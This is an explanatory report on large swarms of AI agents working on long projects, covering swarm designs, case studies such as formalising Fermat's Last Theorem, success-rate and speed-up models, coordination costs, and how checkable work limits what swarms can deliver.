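# Organisation-level AI agent swarms on ultra long tasks: software development, open science and merger analysis

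## What an agent swarm is and what counts as an ultra long task

An organisation-level agent swarm is a group of dozens to thousands of AI agents that divide a large project, work on the parts in parallel and combine the results with little human direction. In 2026, swarms became available to ordinary users as a product. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a manual page for its Antigravity programming tool, describes named agents that split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. Developers have assigned swarms to write compilers, databases and mathematical proofs. It is much less clear which projects lasting weeks or months a swarm can finish, and how much success depends on someone being able to check the work.

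### Agents, harnesses and context windows

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a spreadsheet. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it proposes, such as running a command or opening a file. The harness also assembles the text the model reads at each step, including the results of earlier actions. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the agent as the model and harness together. It treats verification as a separate element, in which a program, a person or another model checks the result against the task's requirements.

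At each step the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are pieces of text mostly a little shorter than a word. In one set of experiments at Microsoft Research, the window held 272,000 tokens, perhaps 200,000 English words. The source code of PHP, a common programming language, has 2.8 million lines, which would fill that window about a hundred times at ten tokens a line. Osmani writes in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a practitioner's guide, that when a single agent works on a large codebase, important details drop out of the conversation as it grows.

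A swarm gives each piece of the work its own context window and lets the pieces proceed at the same time. It is still disputed whether this produces better results or only the same results sooner. The word "swarm" is disputed too. The newsletter Understanding AI reports complaints that it makes a neutral technique sound frightening, but keeps the term because the agents are mostly clones of one another. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, prefer "AI organisation", which for them also requires different kinds of agents, fixed rules of coordination, procedures for hiring and dismissing agents, and learning from one project to the next. Few of the large swarms built so far would meet that definition. This report uses "organisation-level" more loosely, to mean that a swarm is large enough to need planning, division of labour, shared records, review and integration, as a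 firm does.

The idea of organisation-level AI is older than the working systems. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress, running from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to "organisations", meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Early in 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* that people overlook the collective advantages of AI workers, above all that a firm could copy its best one as often as it liked. Agents cooperated poorly at the time, and Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, compared the AIs of mid-2025 to cavemen. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI has since trained some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Brown called this very difficult, partly because models trained to reason alone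 lost track of their reasoning when messages arrived.

### One project from start to finish

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof fills 129 pages. Rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, is a large project, and Anthropic had swarms do it twice in 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), a post by five Anthropic employees, describes the second run, which used 1,000 agents. The Russian technology site iXBT retells that run stage by stage in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

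The researchers set the goal of proving 60 statements, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller results, already proved) from the first run. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and left the agents to organise the rest. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in a shared database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 helpers.

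Each helper worked on its own virtual machine and its own branch in Git, the standard program for tracking changes that many people make to the same files. A branch is a private line of work. When a helper finished a proof, it ran Lean's checker and asked to merge the branch into the shared main version, where a grader checked the proof again.

After about 27 minutes the swarm had three proofs, and the lead changed the plan. Helpers had judged 47 statements too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved almost all the helpers to the other ten, which the swarm proved in about 70 minutes. It then returned to the 47 hard ones. By then, helpers were increasingly writing and taking subtasks without waiting for the lead. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument rests. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at below 1%.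 About 750 helpers broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and completed it after 28.4 hours. Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

This is a company's account of its own model, and Martin calls the run a toy experiment. The list of milestones had also already divided much of the work. With Lean, review took almost no effort, which is unusual. In ordinary software the reviewers are often agents too, and they miss things. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, tried one reviewer that saw a worker's full transcript, another that saw only the output and a third that saw only the codebase. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that none of them caught everything, and that the combination was more reliable than any one.

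### Two ways to organise a swarm

Cursor's system is an orchestrator-worker swarm, in which one or more planning agents split the goal and assign the pieces to workers. The planners are expensive, capable models that break the goal into smaller and smaller tasks but write no code. The workers are cheaper models that carry out the tasks and do no planning, so each worker's context window has to hold only its own small task.

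Under this design, two planners sometimes built the same idea in different places and in incompatible ways, with neither having any record of the other's work. Cursor responded by making agents write their decisions into shared design documents. An earlier Cursor swarm, which built a web browser, used a single integrator agent to resolve conflicts between the workers' changes. According to The Decoder, the integrator created more bottlenecks than it removed. In Cursor's own account, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes the browser as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

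According to *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research paper by Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), orchestration has a general limit because the orchestrator has to follow all the workers and fit their contributions together, however many there are. The alternative is a self-organised swarm, which has no central planner and whose agents choose and claim their own work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early example, in which sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Each agent picked its own tasks and claimed them with lock files in the shared repository.

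Agensh extends this to as many as 1,024 agents. In its tests, the swarm has to rebuild existing programs, such as the document converter pandoc, from scratch. The agents can run the original program but cannot read its code, so they use it as a reference implementation, a program whose output shows what the new one should produce. Every worker goes through the same five steps.

1. Gather context. The worker reads the goal, the messages and the other workers' notes, and runs the original program to find behaviour that nobody has rebuilt yet.
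2. Claim a sub-task. It posts a short note naming the part it is taking. If two claims overlap, the two workers settle the matter by direct message.
3. Act. It writes the code in its private copy of the project and posts any finding that could save others time.
4. Verify. It runs the original and its own version on the same inputs, compares the outputs and revises until they agree.
5. Merge. It adds its code to the shared version and posts what it changed, with the evidence. If another worker's change gets in the way, it takes in the latest version, tests again and makes another attempt.

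Then it starts again at the first step. Three services support the loop: a Git repository for the work, a chat system, and a board of short notes with labels such as FACT, CLAIM and FAIL. FAIL notes record ideas that turned out wrong, and the prompt ranks them as the most valuable because they keep other workers from repeating the same mistake. Direct messages and new notes can reach a worker mid-turn, but ordinary chat arrives only in the next turn.

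The loop exists only as instructions in the prompt, which is identical for all workers apart from an identification number. The harness provides some outside direction. It starts the agents one after another so that their first claims collide less, prompts any agent that has been idle for ten minutes, and instructs all agents to stop adding features 45 minutes before the end. In these tests, scores generally rose with the number of agents.

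Ethan Mollick, who teaches management and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had expected that designing how agents are organised would take years of careful work, much like building a company. He changed his mind after OpenAI put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. The only structure imposed on them was a few groups, one change of direction and a channel for passing the best ideas between groups.

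Anthropic's first Fermat run is partly evidence against this. Early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state, and the agents recovered only on a purpose-built platform that recorded which statements depended on which. The second run used a newer model and managed with a plain database. The rules can apparently become quite minimal as models improve, but no large swarm described here worked without a shared record of who was doing what. Mollick also says he does not know how self-organising agents cope with the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time.

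### Four measures of length

Reports about long AI projects mix up four quantities. Human working time is the hours a skilled person would need for the task. Elapsed time is the time between start and finish. Total agent time is the sum of all the agents' hours. Tokens used measure how much text the models read and wrote, and largely determine the cost.

In an invented example, a firm needs a program that converts thirty years of accounts from an obsolete format. A skilled programmer would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to write it. Ten agents finish it in 40 hours. Fifty agents take 12 hours rather than 8 because they interfere with one another's work. Each agent writes 40,000 tokens an hour.

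| | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Elapsed time | 40 hours | 12 hours |
| Total agent time | 400 hours | 600 hours |
| Tokens written | 16 million | 24 million |

A press release could truthfully call this a 12-hour project, a 600-hour project or a ten-week project. Even the token figure is slippery, because a model reads its context again at every step. If each agent takes 60 steps an hour with 100,000 tokens in its window, the fifty agents read 3.6 billion tokens in order to write 24 million. (Providers usually charge less for text that a model has just read, so the bill does not grow in proportion.)

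These measures changed by different amounts, and probably in different directions, between the two Fermat runs. Elapsed time fell about ninefold, from 11 days to 28.7 hours. Output tokens fell from about 6 billion to a third of that. Total agent time probably rose. Anthropic says only that the first run used "dozens" of agents, but fifty working for all 11 days would total 13,200 agent-hours, while a thousand working throughout the second run would total 28,700. Human working time is unknown. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), which announced the first run, mentions a community effort that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began in 2024. That effort had not produced a complete proof by the time of the announcement.

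An ultra long task is a project that would take a skilled person or a team at least 40 working hours, and often months. The definition uses human working time because that stays the same whatever machine attempts the task. A swarm can therefore complete an ultra long task in six hours, and a task that would take a person an afternoon doesn't count even if an agent spends a weekend on it. Human working time is still a rough measure, because someone who knows a codebase works several times faster than a newcomer, and the number of hours a person would need has little meaning for a problem that nobody had solved before.

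The time horizon uses the same yardstick to describe an AI system. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve of the chance of success against task length. The curve can be written as

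p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is eight hours and β is 1. The system then succeeds half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of two hours or less. On a 40-hour task its chance would be one in six. None of this describes how long the agent itself runs, which might be twenty minutes. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained pieces of software work with automatic scoring, so applying a horizon to a swarm on a months-long project is an extrapolation.

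### Three test cases

Two projects of the same length can differ greatly in what the swarm has to deliver and in who decides whether it is good enough. In software development, the swarm delivers a program that the customer can run, and a test suite often largely establishes whether the program is good enough before any person looks at it.

In open science, the deliverable is a research result published with its data, code and methods, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis before they accept it. Open science is easy to confuse with open-ended research, in which nobody has fixed the question or knows what would count as an answer in advance. Repeating a published analysis on public data, for example, is open science with a fixed question. A drug company may also do open-ended research in secret, as when it searches for new compounds.

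The third case is the analysis that a company commissions before it buys another. The buyer's analysts go through the accounts, contracts and market of the company for sale, known as the target, and deliver a financial model, a list of risks and a view of what price is worth paying. The buyer's managers, advisers and lenders accept the analysis or send it back. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends at delivery from work that stays open while others assess it or later events force a revision. Merger analysis is mostly the second kind. A bad quarter or the loss of a large customer can reopen it at any time before signing. The buyer may not learn for years whether the price was right, and may never learn if the deal falls through.

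## Theory: what adding agents can and cannot do for a long project

An agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer. The simplest explanation is that a long task contains more steps at which something can go wrong. Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), turned this idea into a formula. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. The chance of getting through the whole task is then

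S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the human working time and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so T50 acts as a half-life.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours. A 40-hour task lasts two and a half half-lives, and the agent completes it about 18% of the time. A 160-hour task, roughly a month's work for one person, lasts ten half-lives, and the chance drops to about 0.1%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

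The formula holds if a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed and that fail independently of one another. The length of the subtasks does not matter, since six 10-minute subtasks carry the same total risk as one 60-minute task. The model also implies that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes, and that an agent is no less likely to fail in its thirtieth hour than in its first.

### Testing the constant failure rate

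METR's data can be used to test Ord's model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* describes 80% horizons in general as roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.2. Both ratios are below 0.32, which means agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. This suggests a flatter success curve, which would also fall more slowly on long tasks.

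Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a flatter curve to METR's data. It adds one parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure per hour falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is more likely to complete the rest. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. (The ratios of 0.25 and 0.2 correspond to κ of about 0.8 and 0.7.) Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower than that of smaller models.

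These results persuaded Ord that his earlier model was too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. It uses β = 0.86 for METR's curve, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

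| Curve | 1-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | 96% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) | 88% | 30% | 6% |
| METR's curve (β = 0.86) | 92% | 31% | 12% |
| People's κ (0.37), same horizon | 78% | 38% | 20% |

Hamilton's curve and METR's give estimates for an AI agent on a month's work that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. We cannot tell from the data which is right. Each curve fitted better for seven of the fourteen models, because the two are almost identical in the middle range, where most of the measurements lie.

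The meaning of a falling failure rate is also somewhat uncertain. Hamilton inferred the decline by comparing tasks of different lengths, not by observing it within a single long task, and longer tasks also tend to be harder. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Even if the risk is constant within each task, the average success rate across tasks falls more slowly than an exponential curve.

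Dividing a project does not, by itself, make success more likely on any of these curves. Suppose that four agents each take a 40-hour quarter of the 160-hour project, and that all four have to succeed. With a constant failure rate, their joint chance is still 0.1%. With κ at 0.6, it is 0.8%, compared with 6% for a single agent, because each new agent starts in the period when failures are most frequent. (If the falling rate comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, this disadvantage disappears.) Dividing the project more finely makes success depend on how reliable agents are at short tasks. If a project has 1,000 pieces, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that it has no faults is only about 1 in 23,000. Checking each piece and redoing the bad ones greatly improves these odds. Without checking, a swarm needs very reliable workers, and the curves disagree again about how long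 a task agents can complete that reliably. According to Ord, the tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

More agents can still help by giving each piece of work a smaller context, making repeated attempts at the same piece, and finishing the whole project sooner.

### Smaller contexts

The calculation above assumed that an agent with a quarter of the project makes as many errors per hour as an agent with all of it, which may be wrong. Lin pictures a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small units of work at the leaves. A single agent has to visit every leaf while keeping the branches above it and the overall goal in its context. Lin thinks this is why long-running agents drift, either losing sight of the plan while they concentrate on the detail or keeping to the plan and doing the detail badly. In Cursor's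 swarms, no planner or worker has to handle both the plan and the detail. Lin suspects that this separation, more than parallel work, is why those swarms scale.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives a simpler example. If one agent does five independent subtasks in a row and each takes up 40,000 tokens, it starts the fifth with 160,000 tokens of irrelevant material in its context, whereas five separate agents would each start without any.

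The gain from adding agents depends on the subtasks being largely independent. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks divide well enough, but calls the true proportion an open problem. Division can go wrong in merger analysis, where one agent might read a contract that lets a customer leave if the company changes hands, while another sees in the accounts that the same customer brings in 40% of sales. The danger becomes apparent only if someone puts the two facts together. Agents can write notes for one another, but a note helps only if its writer knows what will matter to the others. The newsletter Pathways AI adds that some of the knowledge jobs depend on is very hard for people to put into words.

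The argument also concerns dividing the context, which does not strictly require many agents. One agent could work through the pieces in turn, clearing its context after each and leaving itself written notes. It would finish later than several agents working in parallel, but its contexts would be just as small.

### Repeated attempts and shared mistakes

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each attempt at a 40-hour task has an 18% chance of success, ten agents working separately would have an 86% chance of at least one success. For the 160-hour task, a 90% chance of at least one success would take 2,357 attempts under the constant failure rate, but only 36 with κ at 0.6. In either case, someone or something has to identify the successful attempt.

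The formula also assumes that the attempts fail independently, which is doubtful when all the agents are copies of one model. Suppose the model misreads the goal in half of all projects in a way that ruins every attempt, and in the other half each attempt succeeds 36% of the time. A single attempt still succeeds 18% of the time on average. But ten attempts now give only a 49% chance of at least one success, and adding more copies can't raise it above 50%. An experimenter who measured only single attempts couldn't tell this case from the independent one.

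Shared mistakes also weaken review. If each of three reviewers independently misses a fifth of the faults, fewer than 1% get past all three. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same things, a fifth still get through. Cursor therefore varied its reviewers' models, training, "personality" and the information they were given, and Lin thinks combining them probably did much to keep the quality up. He does not report how much the errors of two copies overlap, so the size of the problem is unclear. Pathways AI makes a similar case for mixing models from several companies, because one may have been trained on data that another never had.

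Messages between agents stop them from repeating work, but can also spread an error that only one agent would otherwise have made. In the Microsoft system described earlier, a mistaken FAIL note could turn every other worker away from an approach that works. Understanding AI also warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. These risks are a reason to keep some agents separate when a swarm relies on repeated attempts, at least at the start.

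### How much faster a swarm can be

Some work cannot begin until other work has finished. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this limits what extra processors can achieve, and the same reasoning applies to agents. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest perfectly, the whole project runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as it would with one agent. As N grows, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/s. A project with a serial share of 5% can therefore never go more than 20 times as fast. If it would take one agent 400 hours, 20 of those hours remain however many agents join.

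A serial share can come from a design decision that all later code depends on, a three-day laboratory experiment, or the final assembly of the parts. In the second Fermat run, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem was still holding up the whole proof long after the swarm had proved many of the easier statements.

Amdahl's law doesn't account for agents slowing one another down. Economists who study research teams use a single number, λ, to cover both this interference and the limit that Amdahl's law describes. This report calls λ the parallel exponent. N agents work N^λ times as fast as one. At λ = 1 a thousand agents are a thousand times as fast, and at λ = 0 they are no faster than one. Ord, quoted in Understanding AI, says economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter.

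One can calculate λ from two swarms of different sizes that reach the same result by dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. In the invented accounting project from the previous section, 10 agents took 40 hours and 50 agents took 12 hours. Five times as many agents finished 3.3 times as fast, so λ was about 0.75.

Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this is very close to economists' estimates for human teams. The next table compares his range with Amdahl's law.

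| Speed-up over one agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |
| Amdahl's law, 5% serial share | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

A project that would take one agent 1,000 hours would take a thousand agents about 32 hours at the lower estimate and 8 at the higher. Total agent time would rise from 1,000 hours to nearly 32,000 at the lower estimate or 8,000 at the higher. That may be acceptable to a buyer who needs the result this week, but one who can wait until next month could use a team of ten, which would finish in roughly 200 to 320 hours and use 2,000 to 3,200 agent-hours.

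The figures for a thousand agents are less reliable than those for ten because they assume that λ stays the same as the swarm grows. Under Amdahl's law, λ falls as agents are added. If 5% of the work is serial, the apparent λ is 0.84 when going from 1 agent to 10, but only 0.07 when going from 100 to 1,000. A thousand agents can give a speed-up of 126 only if less than 1% of the work is serial. Applying a λ measured on small swarms to large ones may therefore greatly overestimate the speed-up, unless almost all of the work can be done in parallel.

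### What coordination costs

Communication is the most obvious reason for λ to fall below 1. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. *Increasing returns to effort are common* says that the work of coordinating people also grows roughly with the square of their number. A shared message board removes the need for private conversations between pairs, but agents still have to read it. If each of a thousand agents posts one 100-token note, one round is 100,000 tokens. Two rounds would fill most of a 272,000-token context window and undo the benefit of small contexts.

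Firms have the same difficulty. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm's size depends on how the cost of coordinating work inside it compares with the cost of buying that work on the market. Lin draws on Coase to explain why organisations settle into layers of small units. An orchestrator-worker swarm has such layers. They keep communication overhead low, but two branches can easily end up solving the same problem separately, as Cursor's planners did.

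If the two solutions are compatible, the only loss is the time spent on one of them. The loss is greater if they are incompatible, because other agents build on both. Agents also conflict when they change the same file at the same time. Lin found that Cursor's workers handled these conflicts badly, usually losing finished work by either overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to a neutral third agent.

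These costs depend heavily on how the swarm is organised. Cursor had two versions of its harness rebuild the database program SQLite using the same model, Grok 4.5. The older version had run into more than 70,000 conflicts when Cursor paused it after about two hours, and it had produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. The newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The older swarm saved changes about 70 times as fast, but much of that activity was evidently agents undoing or repeating one another's work. So λ can change even when the task and model stay the same. Ord's range may well rise as companies train models to work together and build better tools for them, although training won't shorten an experiment that takes three days.

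### Does a swarm get further, or only finish sooner?

So far the swarm has mostly done what one agent could do, but faster. People disagree about whether it can also reach results that one agent never would. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. Noam Brown of OpenAI has a similar view of his company's most famous swarm. Understanding AI reports that he gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the underlying model the rest. He also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents.

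OpenAI, however, promises developers in its GPT-5.6 guide that several agents working together on suitable tasks bring "higher intelligence" as well as faster results. Epoch AI also expects swarms to solve harder tasks, partly because agents can test several strategies when nobody knows in advance which will work. Its main example is Claude Research, a multi-agent search product that beat a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's internal test. But the group used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens. A fair comparison has to give the single agent the same token budget and enough time to use it.

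If swarms only add speed, a single agent with enough time should catch up, and a thousand copies working for a day should not solve a problem that one agent cannot solve in a year. If swarms add capability, the single agent should stop improving at a lower level than the swarm, however long it runs. Early results are mixed. In Anthropic's tests, small teams caught up with a team of 100 when they had more time, while Zhan and colleagues found one task that only a team completed.

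In principle, one agent could imitate any swarm of its own copies by taking each worker's turn in sequence and keeping a separate file for each worker's context. Given unlimited time, it would do everything the swarm does, including making repeated attempts. The claim that a swarm of copies adds capability therefore makes sense only in comparison with an ordinary single agent, which works through one long and increasingly crowded context. A swarm of different models is an exception, since no single model has all their strengths.

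There is some evidence that AI agents do get stuck. Ord points to a chart on METR's page for GPT-5 that shows how the time horizon changes as an agent spends more on a task. For people, cost rises roughly in proportion to length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For the AI agents, more spending eventually adds almost nothing to the length of task they can complete. If a crowded context causes this plateau, dividing the work should raise it, whether the pieces run in parallel or one after another. If the cause is an idea that the model cannot find, more copies will mostly fail in the same place.

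The distinction between speed and capability matters less for projects with a deadline. A buyer who has ten days to decide on a bid cannot use an analysis that would take one agent three months. Speed can also improve capability indirectly, when agents do AI research that leads to a better model, but experiments still take time to run. Brown does not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold gain. By Amdahl's law, if a third of the work had to happen in sequence, no number of agents could make the research more than three times faster.

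## Theory: what makes a project checkable

A swarm can redo faulty work only if something reveals the fault. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether work is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a review or a laboratory experiment. Companies use verifiers to train the models, and swarms use them again during the project.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses the term "verifiable domains" for fields such as coding, chess and parts of mathematics, where a program can check an answer automatically. Models get reliable feedback on a large scale in these fields. Forming hypotheses and designing experiments are much harder to score, and progress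 in coding and mathematics may not carry over to them.

A verifier keeps errors from accumulating during a project. An agent that tests an assumption on the first day loses a day's work if the assumption is wrong, rather than the three weeks it might have spent building on it. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would take experts 40 to 400 hours each. GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed attempts in which the agent was at fault and found signs of weak checking in 524. Better testing could plausibly have exposed the faults before the agents handed in their work. But the figure covers only failures, so we don't know how much more carefully the successful agents checked.

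Some tasks are checkable in training but not in use. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics, where a model can practise on problems that have an answer key but has no key for a new problem. The post adds that an agent can still build checks for parts of a problem while it works.

### Solving and checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid in moments. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

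Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics competition easy to grade, and a thorough test suite saves a reviewer from reading every line of a program. When a swarm is rebuilding existing software, a reference implementation makes its work easier to check.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI eventually to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

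1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, rather than only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1 is a problem that meets all five. A program can measure any proposed arrangement almost instantly and check whether it fits in a smaller hexagon than the last one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps improving the best, works on problems of this kind.

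Wei's evidence for the law is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He acknowledges, however, that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. His evidence therefore includes few cases that could show how AI does on tasks that are hard to verify.

How hard a project is to check depends on what the check covers. Wei writes that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building it takes engineers years. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site loses messages under heavy traffic or exposes its users' passwords. Those faults might take a specialist weeks to find.

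### What a swarm needs as well

Wei's conditions apply to a single task with a single finished solution. A swarm that divides a project among many agents needs four more:

1. It can check the pieces separately, before other agents build on them.
2. It can check the assembled whole.
3. Checking costs less than doing the work again.
4. Agents cannot pass the check without doing the work.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration of separate checking. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would almost certainly fail long before the end.

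The researchers gave each move to separate agents that saw only what they needed for that move. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p above one half, this approaches 1 quickly as k grows. The system also threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, since an agent that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too. It completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models.

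Agreement between agents replaced an outside verifier. This works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the system can detect when two answers are the same. The researchers had also defined the steps in advance. Most ultra long tasks meet none of these conditions. Two programmers who spend four hours on the same feature will not write identical code, and dividing the project sensibly is itself a large part of the work.

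A project can fail as a whole even if each part works on its own. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a software benchmark built around this problem. In its database task, one set of tests checks separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. Another set, which the agents never see, combines these operations in a single query. Agents passed almost all the separate tests but often failed the combined ones, and the gap grew with the size of the program.

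The effort needed to check work varies widely. Rerunning a test suite on a computer takes almost no effort, but Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, uses expert grades that distinguish cases where revising an agent's model would be less efficient than rebuilding it from scratch, so that delegating the work has saved the buyer nothing.

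### A project in forty pieces

The effect of checking is easiest to see in numbers. Take the 160-hour project and the agent with a 16-hour horizon from the previous section, and assume a constant failure rate. An orchestrator cuts the project into 40 pieces of four hours each. An agent gets a four-hour piece right 84% of the time, so without any checking the chance that all 40 are right is

0.84^40 ≈ 0.1%

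Now add a perfect check after each piece and allow up to three tries. A piece fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.16³, or about 0.4%. The chance that all 40 pieces succeed rises to

(1 − 0.16³)^40 ≈ 85%

A piece needs 1.18 tries on average, so the improvement raises the project's total from 160 agent-hours to about 190. If the swarm could check only the finished project, it would need about 1,900 complete attempts, or more than 300,000 agent-hours, for the same chance of success.

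Suppose next that the check misses one error in ten but never rejects correct work. On each try, the piece is right 84% of the time, wrong but accepted 1.6% of the time, and wrong and rejected 14.4% of the time. Only a rejection leads to another try. The chance that a piece ends up right is 0.84 × (1 + 0.144 + 0.144²), or 97.8%, and for the whole project it is

0.978^40 ≈ 42%

| | Every piece accepted | Every piece right |
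|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0.1% |
| Perfect check, three tries | 85% | 85% |
| Check that misses one error in ten, three tries | 89% | 42% |

The swarm appears slightly more successful with the imperfect check than with the perfect one, because the imperfect check accepts all 40 pieces 89% of the time. More than half of those apparently finished projects contain an undetected fault. With the imperfect check, extra tries barely help, and even unlimited tries could not raise the chance of success above 47%, compared with 100% for the perfect check.

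These figures depend on several assumptions, and some of them often fail in practice.

The calculation treats each new try as independent of the last. If the model cannot do one piece in fifty, however often it tries, the chance of finishing stays below 45% even with a perfect check. The check still identifies the failing piece, so a different model or a person can take it over. An imperfect check may also miss the same fault every time.

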